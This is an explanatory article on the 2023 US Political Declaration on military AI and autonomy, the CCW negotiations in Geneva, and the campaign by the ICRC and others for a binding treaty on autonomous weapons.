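# The US Political Declaration on Military AI and the Campaign for a Binding Treaty on Autonomous Weapons

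## Autonomous weapons diplomacy before February 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy describes good practice for armed forces and is not legally binding. More than 50 states endorsed the Declaration, which the United States launched in February 2023. It covers military uses of AI in general. An older diplomatic effort seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons alone, which would prohibit some of them and restrict the rest. A majority of states want such a treaty, as do the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. The United States, Russia and several other military powers have opposed it. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for almost nine years when the Declaration appeared.

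### Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is an old and fairly uncontroversial example. Its radar searches for incoming missiles, its computer identifies which ones threaten the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires without a sailor's order. The crew switches that mode on and can stop the firing.

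Under US policy, Phalanx can count as an autonomous weapon even though its crew can stop the gun. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is only semi-autonomous, because a person picked the target. The same is true if the operator picks a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. But a drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a chosen model is autonomous under the directive, because the operator picked only a type of target.

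Other governments define autonomous weapons differently. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) note *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) acknowledges that there is no agreed legal definition. States were still arguing over a "working characterization" in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

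Military AI is a much wider field than autonomous weapons, and includes logistics, intelligence, surveillance, communications, planning and training. *Lessons from the EU on confidence-building measures around artificial intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) calls autonomous weapons a "small but important subset" of it. A program that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders the strike, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, even though it may strongly influence who dies. Some autonomous weapons also predate modern machine learning, such as Phalanx, which entered service around 1980 and was developed without it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover most military AI.

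### Treaties and political declarations

Diplomats call a treaty or protocol a "legally binding instrument". A government usually signs it and then ratifies it, often after a vote in its legislature. After that, the state has a duty under international law that other states can invoke against it. The relevant treaty here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons. Its amended protocol on landmines, for example, requires parties to report every year on how they are carrying it out. Under Article 9 of the convention, a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, but a party that is at war when the year runs out keeps its obligations until the conflict ends.

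A government can join a political declaration by announcing its endorsement, without ratification by its legislature. States report on their conduct if the text calls for it and they choose to comply. A later government can renounce the commitment in a public statement or stop acting on it.

Governments that choose a political declaration over a treaty give up legal force but gain speed, and sometimes the participation of states that would refuse a treaty. In 2022 Ireland led talks on a declaration about explosive weapons in populated areas, meaning the bombing and shelling of towns and cities. Negotiators finished the text in Geneva in June, and governments adopted it in Dublin on 18 November. *Explosive Weapons Declaration Endorsed* (Abramson 2022) counted 82 endorsing countries, including the United States and 23 other NATO members. They committed to act against the harm that such weapons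 do to civilians. An endorser that keeps shelling towns breaks a promise and can expect other governments to complain, but it does not break a treaty. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, still applies to the shelling, as it did before the declaration.

### How the CCW decides

The CCW dates from 1980. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes it as a framework agreement with general rules and five protocols, each with its own subject and parties. By July 2023, 126 states had joined the convention, but only 97 had accepted the protocol on unexploded munitions. Any party may propose a new protocol on another kind of weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was an encouraging precedent for opponents of autonomous weapons because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

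The CCW's parties adopt protocols by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". If 125 parties favour a text and one objects, the text fails. A single objection can also block a mandate to negotiate, a meeting's agenda or the wording of a report. Angela Kane, a former head of UN disarmament affairs, wrote for the Carnegie Council that the consensus rule was clearly important to states when they chose the CCW to deal with autonomous weapons. In the UN General Assembly, a majority could have outvoted the objectors.

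The parties never formally adopted the consensus rule. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces it to 1980, when delegates approved the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later meetings treated that as a precedent, but in 1995 the UN's legal office advised that it did not bind them and that they could choose another procedure. Rosert acknowledged that states are more likely to obey rules they have all accepted but still proposed a two-thirds majority, and the parties kept consensus.

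Governments that wanted more could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had done so after opponents blocked the bans there, concluding treaties in 1997 and 2008. Both times, they got a strong text by going ahead without some of the most militarily important states. Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons have faced the same trade-off.

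### From informal meetings to guiding principles, 2014–2019

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. They agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014 and held two more, in 2015 and 2016. Attendance was high for meetings of this kind. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 87 states at the first, 90 at the second and 94 at the third.

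In December 2016 the CCW's parties established a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them and to observers, to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, another SIPRI yearbook chapter, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, says this mandate was deliberately vague because states still had very different views of what the problem was after three years of talks. The group met for five days in 2017. In 2018 it agreed on ten "possible" principles, and in 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh. The parties adopted all eleven that November.

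The principles are the main thing the talks produced in this period:

- International humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, and must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The added principle holds that interaction between humans and machines, in whatever form and at whatever stage, should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful.
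- Developers should assess and reduce risks, and guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.
- Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human, or hamper its peaceful uses. States should consider how it might help them comply with the law.
- The CCW is an appropriate forum for the subject.

None of the eleven guiding principles prohibits a weapon or specifies how much human control is required, so a government could accept them all and continue its existing weapons development. The group adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The principle about helping states comply with the law allows for the argument, made by both the United States and Russia, that autonomous weapons could apply force more precisely.

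### Stalemate over definitions and legal form

By 2019 most delegations agreed to focus on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. Russia disagreed, saying that autonomy was already common in existing weapons and not necessarily a problem, and it wanted the group to consider only future systems with advanced AI. India proposed the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a defining trait, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. These disputes were mainly about which weapons to cover. A definition based on the two functions covers Phalanx and many other weapons now in service, while one based on self-learning might cover almost none of them.

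States also disagreed about how to describe the human role. Most used the phrase "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgment", the phrase in its own directive. In 2019 it insisted that the group delete "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report, though earlier reports had used it. Austria, Brazil and Mexico, among others, held that ethics requires direct human agency in decisions to use force. The United States argued that "control" could mean contradictory things and that existing law does not explicitly require a human at any given step.

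In 2021 the group met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the CCW's five-yearly review conference. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes growing support for a "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Delegations also came close to agreeing to prohibit weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, though this would have added little to existing law, which already forbids their use. Proposals that went further, such as a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, did not win consensus.

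They were just as divided over legal form. The ICRC called for binding rules that year, joining the African Union's 55 members, the Non-Aligned Movement and many individual states. Russia considered existing law sufficient and would accept a manual at most. The United States took a position in between. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that on 2 December 2021, fourteen months before the Declaration, an American official in Geneva rejected a legally binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

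The United States was wary of a political declaration that it had not written. The group's Belgian chair suggested a compromise in which a declaration would record the progress so far, followed by a mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States objected that the draft declaration went beyond what states had agreed. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought that a declaration that only repeated the 2019 principles would be too weak. The group adopted no substantive report. The next review conference told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which left the legal form of those measures open.

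Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) blames a few military powers for abusing the consensus rule. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, but a legal overview published for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), also finds a clear majority for a binding instrument. The veto was probably not the only obstacle, because the majority that wanted a treaty had not yet agreed on a text. When the review conference closed, a group of disappointed states conceded in a joint statement published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021) that consensus on which autonomous weapons to regulate, and how, had "not necessarily emerged yet".

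The talks went worse in 2022. In March, just after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the group's agenda, saying that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. A single objection could block the agenda, so the group spent two of the session's five days on procedure and the other three on informal talks with no official standing. In July the group recommended renewing its existing mandate but could not agree whether to meet for 10 or 20 days in 2023.

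### The US rules behind the Declaration

The United States had regulated its own autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09. The department replaced it with an updated version on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the State Department launched the Declaration. Both versions have the same central requirement, that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander could apparently exercise enough judgment by deciding to activate a weapon in a known area, for a limited time and against known kinds of target.

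The directive adds a two-stage approval procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which begins after the early technology work, and three must approve it again before it is fielded for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

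Before development, the officials review the design and plans to confirm that the weapon will be able to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or request further input from the operator. The design must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and lawyers must have made a preliminary review. Before fielding, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need training and a clear way to switch the weapon's functions on and off. This stage also requires a full legal review.

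The directive exempts some weapons from the senior reviews. One exemption covers supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack and fire at objects, not people. An autonomous weapon designed to kill people is not exempt, but the directive does not forbid it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

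Human Rights Watch (2023) said the update revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, and remained an inadequate answer to the legal and ethical risks. The organisation also noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. The procedure may have discouraged risky projects, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted to build. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), specialists read the new text as a clearer route to approval, with no type of weapon off limits.

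The update also tied the directive to a broader policy. In February 2020 the department had adopted five principles for all its uses of AI, in weapons or anywhere else:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what they develop and use.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods and data.
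- *Reliable*: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- *Governable*: people can detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

In October 2021, NATO published principles substantially similar to the American ones. Its thirty member governments had therefore already accepted the outline of the American approach when the State Department began turning it into a declaration for the rest of the world.

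## What the US Declaration says and the case for it, 2023–2024

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). "We invite all states to join us," she said (Malay Mail, 2023). No other government had joined yet. At the same summit, 57 governments, including China's, agreed on a vaguer "call to action" on responsible military AI. The State Department had still announced no endorsers for its own text in October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. US officials negotiated changes with other governments, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the revised Declaration.

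### The ten measures

The November version of the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" take. The best guide to the wording is a commentary of the same name by Steene and Jenks (2023). Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, while Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army's top lawyer, did not. They read "military AI capabilities" to include payroll and recruiting software as well as weapons. Under Measure A, which is general, states should make sure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles.

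Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI lawfully, and should consider how AI could help protect civilians. Legal reviews are only an example, and Steene and Jenks suggest that training in the law of war or a system for reporting violations could also qualify. A government could therefore apparently satisfy B without having a lawyer examine each new system. Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The American model for this is the pair of senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. The Declaration does not define "high-consequence" or specify how senior the officials must be.

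The next four measures concern the people who build and use the systems, and the data that goes into them. Under D, states should minimise "unintended bias". Steene and Jenks explain the word "unintended" with the example of a promotion board. An army short of military police or linguists may want its screening software to favour them. They explain that states are asked only to "minimise" unintended bias because nobody can eliminate it altogether. The word "unintended" is harmless in rules for personnel software but more worrying in rules for targeting, where biased data could lead a system to mistake civilians for fighters, and the state itself would judge which biases it had intended.

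Under E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care". Steene and Jenks say "relevant" is there because designers, commanders and operators do different jobs, and few people do all of them. Appropriate care includes obeying the law of armed conflict, but West (2024) points out in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that the phrase is not a standard in humanitarian or international criminal law.

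Measure F calls for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that a state's "relevant defense personnel" can understand and audit. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that nobody outside the defence establishment needs to be able to do so. The measure therefore gives neither foreign governments nor the state's own parliament a right to inspect this material. Measure G calls for training so that the people who use a system or approve its use know its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much and approving its recommendations without thinking.

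The last three measures are the most technical. Under measure H, each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses". Paul Dean, a senior State Department official, said in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that the worry was that a military might buy an AI application and then use it for something its designers never intended. Measure I calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, which depends on H because testers need to know what the system is for. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the state should check that its safety features have not degraded. Under measure J, states should have "appropriate safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Safeguards can be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor their own flight and self-destruct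 faster than a human controller could react.

Six of the ten measures use some form of the word "appropriate". This is sensible because the same text has to cover both a payroll program and a missile, and Steene and Jenks want testing and safeguards to be stricter where a failure would do more harm. But each endorsing government decides for itself what is appropriate, so a careless one can interpret the word loosely.

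### Commitments without verification

The ten measures are followed by six commitments, and here "should" becomes "will". Endorsing states will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other appropriate efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote the measures, refine them and add others if they see fit;
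- encourage other countries to adopt the measures, "without prejudice" to talks in other forums.

The text provides for no verification. It contains no inspections, no schedule or format for reports, no body to receive them and no procedure for complaints. The closest provision is the promise to publish, which a government could meet by issuing a press release. By comparison, parties to the CCW's amended landmine protocol must report to one another every year.

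The final commitment helped governments that also wanted a treaty. Austria and Ireland, which had pressed for stronger rules in Geneva, could endorse the Declaration without conceding anything in the talks there.

### From twelve measures to ten

The February text had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced in full. One of the two missing from the November version, on nuclear weapons, disappeared. The other, on continuing discussions, moved into the list of commitments, though without its line about applying the practices to arms exports. Many of the remaining ten changed in wording:

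| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | "effective steps" to ensure that states "only" use AI lawfully | "appropriate steps"; "only" removed |
| Senior oversight | "all" military AI with high-consequence applications | "all" removed; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Care | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
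| Auditing | auditable methods and data, with no auditor specified | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
| Training | users understand the system and can make informed judgments | adds the risk of automation bias |
| Switching off | states design systems so that they can be deactivated | deactivation is one example of a safeguard |

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) judged every change except the nuclear one to be either an improvement or very minor. The addition on automation bias is an improvement because the Declaration covers systems that recommend targets to people, and a person who approves every recommendation provides little protection against error. Depp also welcomed the demand for transparency in measure F. Other edits loosened the text. In February, states were supposed to build every military AI system so that someone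 could turn it off, but by November they could apparently choose a different safeguard.

The Declaration dropped "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09. West finds this unsurprising in a text meant to build consensus, because governments had argued for a decade over "human judgment" and the rival phrase "meaningful human control". In West's reading, measures E to G still contain the core of both ideas, which is that trained people make conscious, informed decisions about a system in its context. The "context-informed judgments" in measure G are about whether and how to use a system. West sets aside how closely a person must be involved once an autonomous weapon is operating, which governments had mainly been arguing about.

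The nuclear measure, since dropped, had attracted the most attention at the launch, and DefenseScoop put it in the headline of *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. States were to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. That covered the handling of warnings and advice as well as the launch order. Depp (2023), *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, argued that this norm should be relatively easy to agree on because no country had said it wanted AI to control launches.

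Depp explained in a 2024 article that many prospective endorsers did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them, though they did not object to human control itself. Omitting the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons probably made little practical difference, because the only nuclear-armed endorsers, the United States, Britain and France, had already made it in a joint statement. Depp and other supporters of the Declaration wanted a separate agreement that would bring in the remaining nuclear powers. In May 2024 Dean said that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

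### Who endorsed it

The revised text attracted the endorsements that the first had failed to win. It had 32 endorsers on 1 November, a figure that seems to include the United States, and more than 45 by the middle of the month. The total reached 54 in March 2024, and West gave the same number that September.

The group extended beyond US allies to include Singapore, Malawi, Libya and the Dominican Republic. It had members in all five of the UN's regional groups, although Depp noted that more than half were European. Norway, a NATO member, had not endorsed the declaration by March 2024.

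The more serious absences were Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, which together with North Korea are the six nuclear-armed states outside the group. Several of them are also major developers of military AI. The organisers of the Hague summit had not invited Russia. India and Israel joined neither the Declaration nor the call to action. China had joined the call to action but recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Analysts told the newspaper's Amber Wang that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in accepting limits on its military options.

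### The Maryland meeting and its working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, outside Washington. Of the 54 endorsers, 46 took part, and 14 other countries observed. The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) reports that 161 representatives attended, some of them online. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into policy. Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, a public set of online materials for applying ethical principles to projects.

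The participants divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups, whose leaders and tasks appeared in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*:

- *Assurance*, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards (H to J).
- *Accountability*, under Canada and Portugal, took care, auditability and training (E to G).
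- *Oversight*, under Austria alone, took legal reviews, senior oversight and bias (B to D).

The groups were to work for a year and report to a second plenary in 2025. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" and that the work was meant to help states meet its standards.

Little of that work is public. The clearest public evidence of it is West's paper, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published to support Canada's leadership of the accountability group. West argues that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility can already deal with unlawful harm done through AI, and that commanders need a system that behaves predictably, training in its use, and discipline. This advice is useful, but it comes from one scholar and is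 addressed to one government. Just Security reported that the process stopped with the change of administration in 2025, and the groups do not appear to have published any common guidance before then.

### The case for the Declaration

The most thorough public defence of the Declaration is *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (Kahn, 2024). Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, starts by noting that the Geneva talks dealt only with autonomous weapons, while general agreements on AI safety, such as the one governments reached at Bletchley Park in November 2023, left out military uses. Neither covered software that directs artillery fire or picks out targets for human officers, which militaries were already using in Ukraine and Gaza. The Declaration covered such software with "no carve-outs or exclusions".

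This is a strong argument for the Declaration's breadth, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss software that only recommends targets. But that breadth also makes the Declaration vague. Dean described the measures as "meta rules" that do not depend on any technology or application, so they contain nothing specific about how an officer should check a recommended target.

Defenders also liked that governments could apply the measures as soon as they endorsed them. Depp argued in 2023 that norms could keep up with the technology better than a treaty could, and might later become the blueprint for one. Jenkins wanted "responsible speed", with militaries taking advantage of AI while staying within the law and paying attention to safety. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, thought that even this went too far, since the United States would be accepting restrictions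 that the law did not require and that might hamper its commanders. Depp answered that a biased or unpredictable weapon is a bad weapon, so a competent military would want most of these practices anyway. If so, endorsing the measures was not much of a burden, but a competent military also gained fairly little from it.

The practical help perhaps mattered more to countries with less experience. An earlier Pentagon forum for sharing practice on military AI had 16 participants, and the Declaration drew more than three times as many. It gave officials from countries that were just starting to buy military AI a chance to question people who had been writing rules for it for ten years. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, argued that governments needed a place to discuss their difficulties with one another, away from the activists and companies that attended the REAIM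 summits. These discussions may well have improved some countries' procedures, but they took place in private, so outsiders have little way to tell.

### The Cold War comparison

Kahn calls the Declaration a confidence-building measure, meaning an exchange of information or a shared practice that makes accidents, misreadings and unintended wars less likely. Michael Horowitz, who later joined the Pentagon, and Paul Scharre argued for such measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), two years before the Declaration's launch.

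Horowitz and Scharre were worried about crises short of war. A soldier at a disputed border can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and will adapt it to events that no commander foresaw. An autonomous vehicle follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense. Its commanders may not know what it will do, and the other side may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The risk grows if each country believes its rivals are rushing AI into service, because each then has a reason to cut short its own testing, and all end up with less reliable weapons than they wanted. They thought that even bitter rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that neither chose.

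Kahn draws his precedents from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between their navies. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments on both sides announced major troop manoeuvres in advance so that no one would mistake an exercise for an invasion. The Helsinki precedent helps the defenders' case in one respect, because the Final Act, like the Declaration, was not a treaty. Kahn also cites President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal for mutual surveillance flights. This is a weaker precedent, because the Soviet Union rejected the proposal and an Open Skies treaty was not signed until 1992.

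All of these measures were addressed to an adversary. The hotline was valuable because it reached the Kremlin. The Declaration connected the United States mainly with its friends, and Russia and China promised nothing under it. It did not require states to announce exercises or deployments, and measure F called for transparency only within each state's defence ministry. If an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, the Declaration would give the Chinese captain no information to help identify the incident as an accident, and an American captain would have none in the reverse case.

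The Declaration could still plausibly reduce accidents. Kahn considers its most important function to be encouraging countries to field reliable systems, and a well-tested American drone is less likely to malfunction near a Chinese ship whether or not China has endorsed anything. Horowitz and Scharre likewise count unilateral steps as confidence-building measures. Some endorsers also had tense relations with each other. The U.S. State Department (2023) listed both Greece and Türkiye, whose aircraft have a long history of dangerous encounters over the Aegean. But the Declaration could do much less to keep the major rivals from misreading each other, which was the main purpose of the Cold War measures.

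Kahn would not see this as a fatal flaw. The Cold War measures accumulated over decades, each covering a different part of the problem, and Kahn presents the Declaration as a first step that must be followed by others and by some way to measure progress. Depp, also a supporter, was more impatient. A week after the Maryland meeting, he wrote that "talking only to those who already agree does little to change behavior" and merely records an existing norm. This is hard to dispute for most NATO members, since they had adopted similar principles in 2021. Depp wanted American diplomats to concentrate on undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia, where an endorsement might change what a military did.

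## The case for a binding treaty and the US reply, 2023–2024

Many of the undecided governments Depp had in mind already had their own proposal. On 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after Jenkins presented the Declaration, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and Stop Killer Robots were asking for much the same thing.

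### What the advocates asked for

The most detailed demands came from the ICRC, whose mandate includes promoting humanitarian law. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. States would restrict all the others through a combination of limits:

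- on targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships;
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still make a judgment about a specific attack;
- on the situation, for example by allowing use only where there are no civilians;
- on human supervision, so that someone can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. It would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and regulate other autonomous weapons. His wording did not mention weapons that target people. In October, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric repeated the deadline in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United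 Nations Secretary-General and the President*, and described the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that we must not cross". Guterres added weapons that target people to his proposed prohibitions in a July 2024 report. The two were still appealing for negotiations in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Stop Killer Robots, by then a coalition of more than 250 organisations, called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, meaning that people can understand, limit and stop what a weapon does. It wanted to prohibit weapons that cannot be used with such control and weapons that target people.

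### The reasons for a treaty

The legal argument starts from the fact that users of autonomous weapons do not choose the specific targets. They pick only an area, a period and a "target profile", such as a certain shape or heat signature, and do not know what will match it or when. Under the law, users must still tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the harm each strike may do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) therefore holds that they must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

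The United States agreed that people must make these judgments but disagreed about whether a treaty should set the limits in advance or leave them to the commander.

Advocates also worry about accountability. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a family's car because it resembled a troop carrier. The commander did not choose the car as a target, and the programmer did not know the weapon would be used there. War crimes usually require intent or something close to it, so a court might convict neither of them. West answers that command and state responsibility can already deal with such cases. That is more convincing when the commander was reckless than when the commander followed the manual.

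The argument from dignity is that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a profile. Stop Killer Robots calls this reducing people to data points. The argument would hold even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that expects these weapons to spare civilians.

The last worry is who else will get the weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned at the Hague summit that they can be weapons of mass destruction. An attacker who doesn't need an operator for each drone can launch as many as he can afford. Guterres and Spoljaric added that governments might go to war more readily if they thought the risk to their own soldiers and to civilians was lower. A treaty would not bind armed groups, but it might make the weapons harder for them to buy.

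### One weapon under both sets of rules

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An army could give one the radar and infrared profile of an enemy tank and send it over ten square kilometres of farmland for an hour, and nobody would approve the strike.

Under the Declaration, the army should take steps such as a legal review, and put senior officials in charge of a system with such serious consequences. It should also define the system's uses, test it for them, train the operators and build in safeguards. These precautions are useful because testing might reveal, for instance, that the system misidentifies a combine harvester in the evening sun as a tank. But the measures set no maximum area or time, and the army itself would decide whether it was appropriate to launch the munition while farmers were in the fields.

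The ICRC's rules would also allow an attack on tanks. A tank is a military object by nature, so it will almost certainly still be a lawful target when the munition finds it. But the army would have to limit the area and duration of the attack and choose a place without civilians, and an operator would have to be able to cancel it. If the commander could not predict what the software would strike, the munition would be forbidden even against tanks. Software that kept learning during the attack would probably fail this test.

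Now suppose the enemy's soldiers are travelling in requisitioned utility trucks. Fleeing civilians may be driving the same model, and a truck is a military target only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC would forbid a target profile based on these trucks, while the Declaration would leave the decision to the army's own lawyers and officials.

Finally, the army loads the profile of a person carrying a rifle. To the sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still or crawl towards the enemy for help. A white flag is also ambiguous, since some states regard it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Any of these people could have been a lawful target until seconds earlier, long after the munition was launched. The ICRC would forbid the munition however well it performed in tests.

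Under the Declaration, the army would follow the same steps as for the tank, presumably with more care. Existing law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering, so a conscientious legal review might well reject the weapon, though another country's review might approve it.

Several governments thought the ICRC's limits too rigid. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in the SIPRI yearbook that Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed categorical limits on targets and locations in 2024 because, they argued, whether an attack is lawful depends on its context. Their view is strongest for a front line with no civilians for miles around. Civilians are not in danger there, but soldiers are most likely to be wounded or to surrender there.

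The United States also disputed that a weapon must be explainable to be lawful. A commander might know from thousands of trials that a munition hits only tanks, without knowing how its software recognises them. Pakistan replied that explainability did have a basis in humanitarian law, and that states had never had to think about it before. The American point is a good one if the battlefield resembles the trials. But an enemy will try to make it different, and a commander who cannot explain the software will find it harder to foresee which disguises will fool it.

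### The objection that the Declaration prohibits nothing

Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) objected that the declaration contained no prohibitions and was "a significant step backwards" from what the United States had proposed in Geneva. A campaign official called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

The comparison was with a 2022 proposal by the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Their *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no human command would be responsible. Developers must ensure that commanders can anticipate and control a weapon's effects as far as the law requires. It then lists many good practices,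 including realistic testing, legal reviews and incident investigations. The paper also suggests limits on targets, area and duration, much like the ICRC's, but as measures that states "can" take. Governments would implement the whole text "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily.

Stop Killer Robots was right that the Declaration contained no such prohibitions. But the 2022 prohibitions were modest, because they covered only weapons that were already illegal to use. They would not ban a munition that seeks out and attacks people if its commander could anticipate and control its effects.

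The State Department replied in written answers to Breaking Defense in March 2023. It described the Declaration as "complementary to, but independent of" the Geneva talks, and said the Declaration was broader because it covered all military AI. It also said the United States would continue to promote the joint proposal in Geneva.

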